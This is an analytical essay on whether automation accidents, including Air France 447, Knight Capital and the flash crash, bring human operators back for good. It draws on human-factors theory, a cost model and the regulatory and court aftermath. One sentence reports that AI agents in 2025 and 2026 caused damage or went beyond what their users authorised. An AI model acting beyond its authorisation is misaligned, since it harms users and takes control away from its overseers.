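# Whether automation accidents bring human operators back or only pause their removal

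## What it means to remove an operator, and how to tell a reversal from a pause

Automation transfers work from people to machines, usually in several steps. An airline or a trading firm gives one task to a computer, keeps people to monitor it, and over the years gives it more tasks and keeps fewer people. An operator is a person who performs, monitors or authorises a task while it is going on. Operator removal takes away that person's post, or their authority over the task, because a machine now does it. After a failure that makes the news, many people expect this process to reverse and put people back in charge.

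Four failures between 2009 and 2019 tested that expectation. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, found that ice had probably blocked the speed sensors, after which the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stalled while its pilots were flying it by hand. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and rebounded within the hour, in a "flash crash" that two regulators traced to an automated program selling 75,000 stock-index futures "without regard to price or time" (their report, quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the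 firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people in all, after flight-control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

People were present while each of these systems ran. Pilots sat at the controls of all three aircraft, and senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted holdings accumulate on a monitoring screen as the market opened. Physical absence is therefore a poor test of whether an operator has been removed.

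### The four parts of an operator's role

An operator's role has four parts: doing the task, watching it, authorising it, and being able to take over when the machine fails. A firm can lose any one of them while employing the same number of people.

Removing an operator usually starts with automating the task the operator performs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are mostly checking that the automatic system works and stepping in when it does not. The control room may hold as many people as before, but their job has changed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens,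 2000) makes the same point about automation in general, which "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Watching is harder to preserve than it sounds. Bainbridge, citing wartime and post-war research on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Watching also takes skill, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's argument that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. At Knight, monitoring was weak even though the staff were still in place. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty software. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed the messages as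 alerts and staff did not generally read them. The firm's main risk screen relied entirely on a person looking at it. It raised no alarm, ran late when trading was heavy, and did not show the limits that the person had to compare the figures with.

Authorising differs from watching because it involves an approval step, where nothing happens until the person agrees. Knight had no such step when it deployed new code to its router. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last, and no second technician checked the work because no written procedure required it. An approval step can also become a formality. Bainbridge noted that when a computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone who approves on those terms still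 signs off but may have little real control.

The ability to take over is the hardest part to see because it may go untested for years. It requires skill, which fades without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator must also know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out. The captain of flight 447 was out of the cockpit when the speed readings failed. He returned a minute and a half later, when the aircraft had already stalled and was less than three minutes from hitting the sea. Knight's technology staff were on hand throughout the 45 minutes, but the firm had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router, which kept sending orders while they looked for the cause.

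### Four outcomes and how to measure them

A hypothetical chemical plant helps distinguish the possible responses to an accident. At night, its software starts, adjusts and stops the reactor while two operators sit in the control room, and then a fire breaks out.

In a reversal, people regain a task or an authority that automation had taken, and they keep it, as when the company returns the night-time decisions to the operators for good. In a pause, the company switches the software off for a while and later restores it to the same scope or a wider one. In a substitution, the company responds to the accident with a new automated control or a redesign rather than an added person. It might, for example, fit a device that shuts the reactor down at a set pressure without waiting for anyone. In retraining, it might send both operators to a simulator without reassigning any duties.

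Nothing stops the company from doing several of these at once. It could have a person approve each start-up, fit the pressure cut-off, run the simulator course and suspend automatic running until the spring. Asking what the fire led to would then have four correct answers, one for each task or measure. Real accidents tend to look like this. The BEA's 41 recommendations after flight 447 covered both pilot training and cockpit ergonomics, so the same crash pointed towards retraining and towards redesign. (A recommendation is not yet an outcome, of course. Someone has to carry it out.)

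Four measures help to sort the cases, and they do not always agree.

| Outcome | Number of people | Authority over the machine | Share of actions that need a person | Time until automation regains its earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Often rises | Passes to people and stays there | Rises and stays up | Not reached |
| Pause | May rise, then falls back | Passes to people for a while | Rises, then falls back | A finite number of months or years |
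| Substitution | Usually unchanged | Software keeps it, within a new limit | Unchanged or lower | Short, or no interruption |
| Retraining | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No interruption |

The number of people is the easiest thing to count, and it is somewhat informative. During the long American dispute over whether airliners needed a third crew member, United Air Lines and the pilots' union ran an evaluation in 1969 that credited the third person with spotting significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, reviewed that claim and a Boeing study that reached the opposite conclusion about safety, and favored the two-person crew. But the number of people doesn't show whether they have any power over the machine.

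Authority concerns whose action takes effect when the person and the machine conflict, and whether the person has a working way to override the machine. Operators can have more or less authority in practice than they have formally. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, keeping more control than their employer intended.

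The share of actions that need a person means little unless one knows which step the person approves, because the share depends on what counts as an action. At Knight, the router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. Had a person approved every customer order, the share would have been 100 per cent if each customer order counted as an action, but about one approval for every 19,000 trades if each trade did. Those approvals would not have caught the fault, because nothing was wrong with the customers' orders.

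### Year 10 and year 16

The remaining measure, the time until automation regains its earlier level, is the hardest to use. Suppose the chemical works switches off its night-time software in the year of the fire, year 0, and operators run the reactor by hand until year 15, when the company restores the software in full. A historian writing in year 10 would see that people had taken the work back and held it for a decade, and would call this a reversal. One writing in year 16 would call it a pause, though both would have the facts right as of the year they wrote.

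Seeing the software back in use is enough to show that a stop was a pause, but no observation can confirm a reversal, because the software might return next year. Statisticians call a record censored when observation ends before the event that would decide the matter. A longer stop is stronger evidence of a reversal. If every interrupted automation had a 5 per cent chance of resuming in any given year, 90 per cent would still be stopped after two years, about 60 per cent after ten and about 21 per cent after thirty. A stop that has lasted two years is therefore almost no evidence that people have the work back for good. In a faster-moving field, where the chance might be 30 per cent a year, only about half of the stops would last two years, and one that did would be rather stronger evidence.

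American aviation has a real case with nearly the same dates, which McLucas and colleagues set out in a chronology. After the Second World War, the airlines took over military four-engine transports that had carried a flight engineer, a third crew member who managed the engines and systems, and converted them to two-person cockpits. A series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft led President Truman to appoint a board of inquiry in 1947, and hearings on crew size followed. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, required a flight engineer on transports certified for take-off above 80,000 pounds. The change looked permanent ten years later, when the first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, entered service under that rule with a minimum crew of three. In 1965, seventeen years after the rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight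 limit with a test based on workload and approved the DC-9 for a crew of two.

The match is imperfect because a machine had not clearly taken the engineer's job. The 1948 rule cited the size and complexity of the aircraft, and the airlines argued that the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields, no longer existed on domestic routes. Still, it would have been just as hard in 1958 to tell a reversal from a pause, and the answer again depends on the measure chosen. The rule brought the third seat back for seventeen years, but in practice the seat lasted much longer. In 1970 a federal arbitration panel kept a third crew member on United's 737s, although the FAA had certified the aircraft for two, and in 1980 two-person aircraft still made up only about 24 per cent of the scheduled airline fleet.

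In incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code and browsers) caused damage or went beyond what their users had authorised. Any response to these incidents is at most in its second year. The stop was a pause where a company has already restored the automation to its old level, but where the stop is still in force, it is too early to know whether it is a pause or a reversal.

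### The missing comparison

We can't say that an accident slowed the removal of operators without knowing how fast they would have been removed had it not happened, and even a complete record doesn't include that because nobody observes it.

Suppose the chemical works had cut its control-room staff from twenty to ten in the decade before the fire, one post a year, and still had ten five years after it. Perhaps the cuts would otherwise have continued at the same pace and left five, in which case the fire saved five posts. Perhaps the company would have stopped at ten anyway, because those ten did things that no software could do, and the fire changed nothing. Or perhaps the company had been about to double the pace, and without the fire would have had no operators left. The staff list would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show which one happened.

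The usual remedy is to look at similar places that had no accident. This is of limited help because news of a fire also reaches neighbouring plants, and a regulator that tightens the rules usually does so for everyone. The flight-engineer rule allows a partial comparison because it did not bind everyone. According to McLucas and colleagues, the military and foreign-airline versions of the first jets left out the third position that American airlines had to fill. That suggests the rule kept people in American cockpits who would not otherwise have been there. It does not isolate the effect of the accidents, though, because the pilots' union and the flight engineers had pressed for the third seat at the 1947 hearings, and union contracts, arbitration and a strike at the airline Wien later did much to determine who sat in it.

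A trend that began long before an accident can also make the accident's effect hard to judge. Two-person jets had flown in American airline service since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they accounted for 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures. In July 1981, McLucas and colleagues found that a third crew member on the DC-9-80, or on the Boeing 757 and 767 then in development, "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Large airliners had thus already gone from three crew members to two, in principle and increasingly in practice, decades before flight 447 and the 737 MAX crashes. The A330 and the 737 MAX both needed only two pilots at the controls, though flight 447 carried a third so that the pilots could take turns to rest. The number needed at the controls was two both before and after those crashes, which could mean that the accidents had no effect on crew size or that they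 stopped a move to one.

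## Why an accident might or might not bring operators back

Nobody can observe what an airline or trading firm would have done if its accident hadn't happened, so expectations about how accidents affect automation rest partly on theory. Political scientists who study disasters have reason to think operators could return permanently, while safety researchers have reason to think any such change fades. Specialists in how people work with machines worry more about the kind of job a returning operator gets. None of these researchers set out to explain operator removal, so applying their arguments to it requires some extrapolation.

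### Disasters open a window for new rules

The best reason to expect operators to come back and stay is that a law can outlast the public mood that produced it. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that makes the public and politicians attend to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the issue.

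Operator removal fits this pattern fairly well. Before an accident, the saving from removing an operator is easy to see and the risk is not. Deaths in an accident make the risk visible, and groups with a stake in the post get a hearing, as the pilots' union and the flight engineers did over cockpit crews in 1947. According to *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, people who promote a particular policy use stories about such events to argue for changes that would prevent the next one. Putting a person back suits this kind of argument because it is easy to explain that somebody should have been watching.

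The public may also want a person there for reasons that have little to do with preventing accidents. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". Some law already reflects this. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites the American regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Courts consistently upheld it while autopilots took over most of the flying. She grants that the rule makes some sense, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it does.

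Insurers might push the same way, because an insurer that has just paid for a disaster can charge more to cover a plant with nobody on duty, but the evidence for this is thinner. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents and found that the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had left the underwriters "neutralised by competition". An insurer that insists on a larger crew can lose the customer to a competitor.

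Even when an accident makes new policy possible, that policy may not bring operators back. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea of the focusing event to the political scientist John Kingdon. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and politics run in separate streams, and a new policy becomes possible when they meet. The solution that benefits is therefore often one that somebody had ready, which could be a union's demand for another crew member or, equally, a manufacturer's new warning device. Not every disaster works as a focusing event, and policymakers also have to learn something from the disaster before policy changes.

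Whether operators return also depends on the form of the rule. Rasmussen described a trend in American safety law away from detailed prescriptions and towards general duties, such as the duty to provide a workplace free of recognised hazards. General duties leave companies to decide how to comply, and a company can often do so with software. Public anger after an accident may therefore lead to a strict new law without bringing operators back.

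### Attention fades and the wage bill doesn't

Rasmussen's own theory is the strongest argument that operators come back only for a while. He pictured an organisation's work as taking place inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the organisation goes bankrupt, past another its staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third an accident happens. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, while staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the third edge, with small daily variations that he compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while they last.

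An organisation with several layers of protection may not notice its safety margin shrinking, because when one layer lapses the others still prevent an accident. An operator watching an automated system is one such layer. If a plant removes that operator from the night shift, its output is the same and its costs are lower on nearly every night. The saving appears in the next set of accounts, but the extra risk may not become apparent for twenty years. Rasmussen argues that competition makes this worse by focusing managers on short-term financial survival.

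He supported the theory with court reports on disasters that included the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He read these accidents as the result of many people trying to save money or time in their own departments over a long period, rather than of independent errors that happened to coincide. In his view, if one trigger had been missing, another would probably have set off the accident. But court reports cover only cases in which drift ended badly, and leave out companies that kept their safety margins or lost them without an accident. They show that drift can precede a disaster, but they are little help in judging how common or how fast it is.

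Research on organisational forgetting bears more directly on what follows an accident. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) develops and tests a model in which firms alternate between periods of learning and forgetting. A serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. Shareholders and customers still want these, which helps to explain why a firm might change back. According to *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, a theoretical treatment of the same cycle, the focus on safety then diminishes over time. This research is still at an early stage, and Broekema (2025) wrote *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* largely to encourage more of it.

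One difficulty for this view is that automated controls are also layers of protection that firms can let lapse. Elish notes that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was a Volvo whose own safety features did not operate while Uber's software was driving. So drift alone doesn't explain why firms would remove operators but keep the software. The explanation has to be cost, because firms pay operators every month, while an existing software limit usually costs little to leave running. Managers looking for savings therefore have less reason to turn it off.

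### The operator stays and the job gets worse

An accident can also change operators' work while keeping their number the same or raising it. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She described this as a paradox in which automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling it could do.

What an operator can contribute depends on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended making it automatic. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable. When there is less time, thoroughly practised responses may save some, but they require frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences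 of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the plant.

An operator put back beside a machine that rarely fails gets almost no practice, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training. A company that brings back the operator but skips the training gets less protection than it thinks. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which a person monitors AI agents.

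Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the crew of flight 447 and the operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. The plant's operators did switch off pumps that the safety system had started, and early headlines blamed human error. But their control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them by staying full throughout.

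Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots makes this outcome more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already assigned blame. Operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and they could see that something was wrong, even if they could do little about it.

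A company under pressure after an accident might therefore add an approval step that does little to prevent the next one but does much to settle who will be held responsible for it. Tesla's 2015 proposal, which Elish describes, had the driver approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. A step like that raises the share of actions that need a person but leaves control over how the car drives roughly unchanged. Elish studied a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States, and said explicitly that her subject was cultural blame, not legal liability. Her work makes it plausible that a firm gains from having a person to blame, but it doesn't show that firms add people for that reason.

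### A firm's choice between a person and an automated control

A simple cost model shows when each expectation would come true. Suppose an accident would cost a firm L and has probability p in any year. The firm can employ a person, who costs w a year and prevents a share h of the loss, or install an automated control, which costs g a year and prevents a share a. The person is then worth hpL − w a year to the firm, and the control is worth apL − g. If the firm can have only one of them and considers only its own money, it picks the one worth more, or neither if both values are negative.

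In this invented example, the accident would cost $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, so the firm's expected loss is $5 million a year if it does nothing. Keeping a human operator costs $2 million a year, since a round-the-clock post needs several people, and prevents 60 per cent of the loss. The control costs $0.2 million a year, and the share of the loss it prevents varies between the cases.

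| Yearly chance of an accident | Share of loss the control prevents | Yearly value of the person | Yearly value of the control | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $1.0m | $2.3m | Control |
| 5% | 20% | $1.0m | $0.8m | Person |
| 3% | 20% | −$0.2m | $0.4m | Control |

The person prevents more of the loss than the control does in every row, but the firm still picks the control in two of them. A person costs $1.8 million more, so the firm gains from choosing one only if the person prevents at least that much extra loss. At a 5 per cent risk, the firm does better with any control that prevents more than 24 per cent of the loss. In the model, firms can therefore substitute a control for a person without anyone being forgetful or acting in bad faith.

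The operator's advantage in the second row is also fragile. It disappears if the operator prevents 55 per cent of the loss instead of 60, so even a moderate form of the problems Bainbridge described would change the choice. For a failure that is over in seconds, h is close to zero and the operator is never worth the money.

The last row describes a pause. Only the firm's estimate of the risk has changed, but the operator has gone from the better buy to a net cost. This could easily happen at a firm that estimates risk by counting accidents. If it has just had its first accident in twenty years, it estimates a yearly risk of 5 per cent and, with the weaker control on offer, hires the operator. With these numbers the operator is the better choice only while the estimate stays above 4.5 per cent. After three years without another accident, the estimate falls to one in 23, or 4.3 per cent, and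 the firm switches to the control. After thirteen such years the estimate is about 3 per cent, and by then the operator would not be worth the wage even if there were no control to buy.

That reasoning is mistaken because p is the risk without an operator, but the firm has been counting years in which it had one. If the operator prevents 60 per cent of accidents, an accident-free year provides only 0.4 times as much evidence about p as it would if there were no operator. A firm that allowed for this would keep its operator for six years instead of three. The better an operator is at preventing accidents, the less the firm can learn from accident-free years about whether it could do without one.

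### What the model leaves out

The loss L covers only what the firm pays. Passengers, neighbours and customers may lose much more. Suppose an accident does another $100 million of harm to outsiders, and courts or insurers make the firm pay for it. In the last row, the person would then be worth $1.6 million a year and the control $1.0 million, so the firm would keep its operator even after the quiet years. In the first row, the control would still be worth more, at $4.8 million against $4.0 million. Making firms pay for the harm they do to others favours whichever remedy prevents more of it, but a cheap control that works nearly as well as a person can still be worth more to the firm.

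Firms can also use both remedies. If the person and the control miss failures independently, a control that stops 20 per cent of the loss and a person who stops 60 per cent together stop 68 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk the pair is worth $1.2 million a year, slightly more than the person alone. With the stronger control the pair stops 80 per cent and is worth $1.8 million, less than the $2.3 million from the control alone, because the control already prevents half of what the person could have caught. If they instead catch different failures, with the control handling sudden faults and the person unfamiliar ones, the pair could stop more of the loss, and it would be the best choice if it stopped more than 90 per cent.

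The model also measures a person's value only by the losses they prevent. If Elish is right, the person may also be worth something for absorbing blame that would otherwise reach the company or its product. In the first row, the firm would choose the person over the better control only if absorbing blame were worth more than $1.3 million a year, and its reason for hiring the operator would then be unrelated to preventing accidents.

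A rule that binds every competitor changes the calculation most. Suppose a firm that hires an operator on its own has to raise its prices and loses $1.5 million a year in business to rivals that haven't hired one. The operator then effectively costs $3.5 million a year and is not worth hiring even at a 5 per cent risk. If the law requires every firm to have an operator, that loss disappears, and firms can pass part of the wage on to customers. With half of it passed on, the operator is worth $0.8 million a year at a 3 per cent risk, twice as much as the weaker control. A firm's estimate of the risk also matters much less, because the firm must keep the operator however low the estimate falls. But firms must keep paying for the operator even after a better control arrives, which gives them all a reason to lobby together against the rule.

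Such a rule could also come too late to keep operators in place. Rasmussen estimated that American regulators usually take six to ten years to develop adequate detailed requirements. In the counting example, the firm that reasons carelessly dismisses its operator after three years and the firm that reasons well does so after six, so both could be running without an operator again before the rule takes effect.

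## Air France 447 and the push for manual flying skill

When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, control passed to two copilots who had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at that altitude. Regulators responded by doing very little to restrict the automation, and they did not add a pilot to the crew. They encouraged crews to fly by hand more often but did not require it or find out whether it happened.

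### The last four minutes

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with three pilots. According to the BEA, the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest at about 2 a.m. Greenwich time. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 hours, was flying. The captain had treated him as his deputy without formally naming him. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who was monitoring, had more than twice as many hours and a management post at the airline, and he took the lead once things went wrong.

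At 2:10:05 the aircraft's speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control, and the flight-control software switched to fallback rules for turning stick movements into movements of the aircraft. These rules lacked the normal protection that stops a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

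The copilot who was flying made large corrections from side to side and pulled the nose up. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds. The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds while the copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. When the captain came back, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

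The turbulence called for only moderate corrections in roll, because even under the fallback rules the software kept the aircraft close to level flight unless someone pushed or pulled the stick. However, several features of the cockpit made the situation hard to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew got no message about it, only an on-screen list of consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times without anyone touching it, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up.

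The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the reading of the wings' angle to the air as invalid. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the reading became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling back up.

All three pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable speed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but that exercise had included none of the messages that filled the screen during the accident. The BEA thought other crews might well have ignored the first brief stall warnings too, since crews in earlier incidents had taken them for false alarms. More broadly, it concluded that the whole arrangement assumed pilots surprised by a failure would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. This crew did neither, and not steadying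 the aircraft made it almost impossible to find the procedure.

### What the investigators asked for

The BEA made six recommendations in December 2009, before anyone had found the wreck. It made ten more in July 2011 and 25 in its final report of July 2012. They are sorted by subject below.

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for recording and locating aircraft | 10 | Longer-lasting underwater beacons; video of the instrument panel |
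| Pilot training, instructors and simulators | 9 | Stall recovery by hand at high altitude; surprise in simulator exercises |
| Search and rescue, air traffic control | 8 | A rescue plan covering the South Atlantic |
| Cockpit design | 6 | A stall warning that keeps working at very low speeds |
| Regulation | 6 | Certification tests that match icing at high altitude; better airline inspections |
| Crew roles | 2 | Criteria for choosing the captain's deputy |

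None of the 41 recommendations asks for less automation or a larger crew. Nearly half concern what happens after an aircraft is in trouble or lost, understandably, since searchers needed almost two years to find this one. The groups overlap a little because the certification tests would also lead to better probes. The regulatory group also responded to a specific failure of oversight. French inspectors checked Air France about 80 times a year, against 350,000 flights, and their in-flight checks had produced no specific criticism, although an internal report at the airline had found that the flying abilities of some long-haul pilots were poor.

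One recommendation comes close to giving people back some authority. If the autopilot or automatic thrust disconnected, a pilot had to press a button to restore it, but the flight director reappeared by itself. The BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review when the crew should have to switch the flight director back on, partly because doing so would prompt them to check what it was displaying. Such a rule would have required the crew to approve its return. The next recommendation would instead have had software hide the flight director's crossbars, or make them show the right command, whenever the stall warning sounded.

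Asking for more crew would have been odd, because the flight already had a spare pilot, who was resting. A larger crew also gives each member less practice. In the six months before the crash, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings, about one for every 23 hours. The other copilot had not landed an A330 since 9 March, and flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. The two recommendations on crew roles therefore dealt with who should be in charge when the captain rests.

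### Probes first, then training

The hardware changed fastest. In April 2009 Air France had started a programme to replace the model of probe on its A330s, and it modified the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. It had replaced all the old probes by 11 June, and by the following February it had switched again, to probes from another manufacturer. EASA had reviewed probe icing before the crash and decided not to make the change mandatory. After the crash it banned the old model from the A330 and A340, raised the technical standard for new probes in October 2009, and in March 2011 proposed certification rules that covered ice crystals.

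EASA did keep pilots flying by hand for longer in one narrow circumstance. A December 2010 directive required crews who had lost their speed readings to wait until the readings had been plausible for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot, because reconnecting it sooner might make the aircraft pitch up or down out of control. Of the changes the BEA lists, this one most clearly transferred authority from the machine to the pilots, though only temporarily.

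Air France added a simulator session in the summer of 2009 that included high-altitude flight under the fallback rules and an approach to a stall. In September Airbus recommended similar practice to its customers. From March 2010 Air France captains had to name a deputy, who would sit on the left and monitor while the other copilot flew. This change reassigned duties between two people but did not reduce the software's role.

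American rules moved in the same direction, though not only because of flight 447. The FAA published new requirements for pilot training in November 2013, partly in response to the 2009 crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo, PBS reported. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, ten years after both accidents. The required training came to include stall recovery, recovery from other loss of control (known as upset recovery) and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation flight 447's copilots faced.

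### Did pilots fly more by hand?

Simulator training does not change how pilots and automation divide the work on ordinary flights. To regain part of that work, pilots would have to fly more by hand with passengers aboard, and regulators asked for this. In a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to do so. The alert does not mention flight 447. It cites a rise in handling errors in data from flights, incidents and accidents, and warns that constant use of the autopilot can erode a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. EASA (2013) then issued a bulletin with non-mandatory recommendations on balancing automation and manual skill.

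The American advice became more specific. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) said that airline policy should encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight when practicable. It also advised airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. Captains were therefore free to judge when hand-flying was safe, but no airline had to reach a set amount. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported on a draft of further guidance that suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), consists of guidance and recommended practices on hand-flying, managing automated systems, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's energy.

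Even a willing airline could offer only a limited kind of hand-flying practice. The 2013 alert suggested hand-flying outside the airspace above 29,000 feet where aircraft pass closer together vertically and airlines require the autopilot. Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet. If its less experienced copilot had flown by hand for half an hour around each of his 18 take-offs and 16 landings in the six months before the accident, he would have had 17 hours of practice, less than 5 per cent of his flying time. Little or none of it would have been in the thin air where he lost control, so he would still have needed a simulator to practise flying there.

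The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) assessed whether the 2013 alert had worked, drawing on visits to nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them. Three years after the alert, the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying and had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 per cent of flight time. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring.

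The auditors also expected opportunities for manual flying to diminish, because the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-based flight procedures that rely on automation. Seven of the ten busiest American airports significantly increased their use of such procedures for arrivals between 2010 and 2013. If the auditors were right, hand-flying could have declined in the same years that regulators were promoting it. Without a count of hours, nobody could say by how much, or how much faster it would have declined without the alerts.

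The audit's recommendations included having the FAA define "pilot monitoring metrics" for airlines to use in training and evaluation, according to AINonline (2016). The agency later drew up a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, that asks operators what they did about the 2017 alert. It planned for 324 responses. The answers could show how many airlines changed their policies, but they would be weaker evidence of how much pilots fly by hand, because an airline can permit hand-flying in its manual while its crews keep using the autopilot.

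It is also uncertain how much extra hand-flying would have helped this crew. The copilot's inputs were poor, but the crew also never recognised that they were in a stall. A NASA study that the FAA cites found that the mental skills involved in recognising a failure erode quickly without practice, and hand-flying in clear weather gives little practice at them. The BEA's recommendations on surprise and on stalls at high altitude addressed what had gone wrong more directly than the general encouragement to fly by hand.

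### The French courts

The BEA does not apportion blame, so that question went to the criminal courts. Elish had described the crew as a moral crumple zone. In April 2023 the companies seemed to have escaped blame when a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding carelessness and negligence but no certain causal link to the deaths (Estado de Minas, *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio*, 2025). The acquittal covered only the criminal charges and came with an acknowledgement of civil liability (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026).

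Prosecutors had asked the first court to drop the charges, but they later appealed and sought convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found both companies guilty and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. The companies could be convicted because they had not grasped how serious the probe failures were and the crash followed from that, whether or not the pilots flew well.

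The Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal again, so the convictions were not final. France's national pilots' union welcomed the ruling and said it would be unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible. The ruling is some evidence against the expectation that blame falls on the operator, although Elish's subject was public blame, and the families waited 17 years for a criminal court to reach this view.

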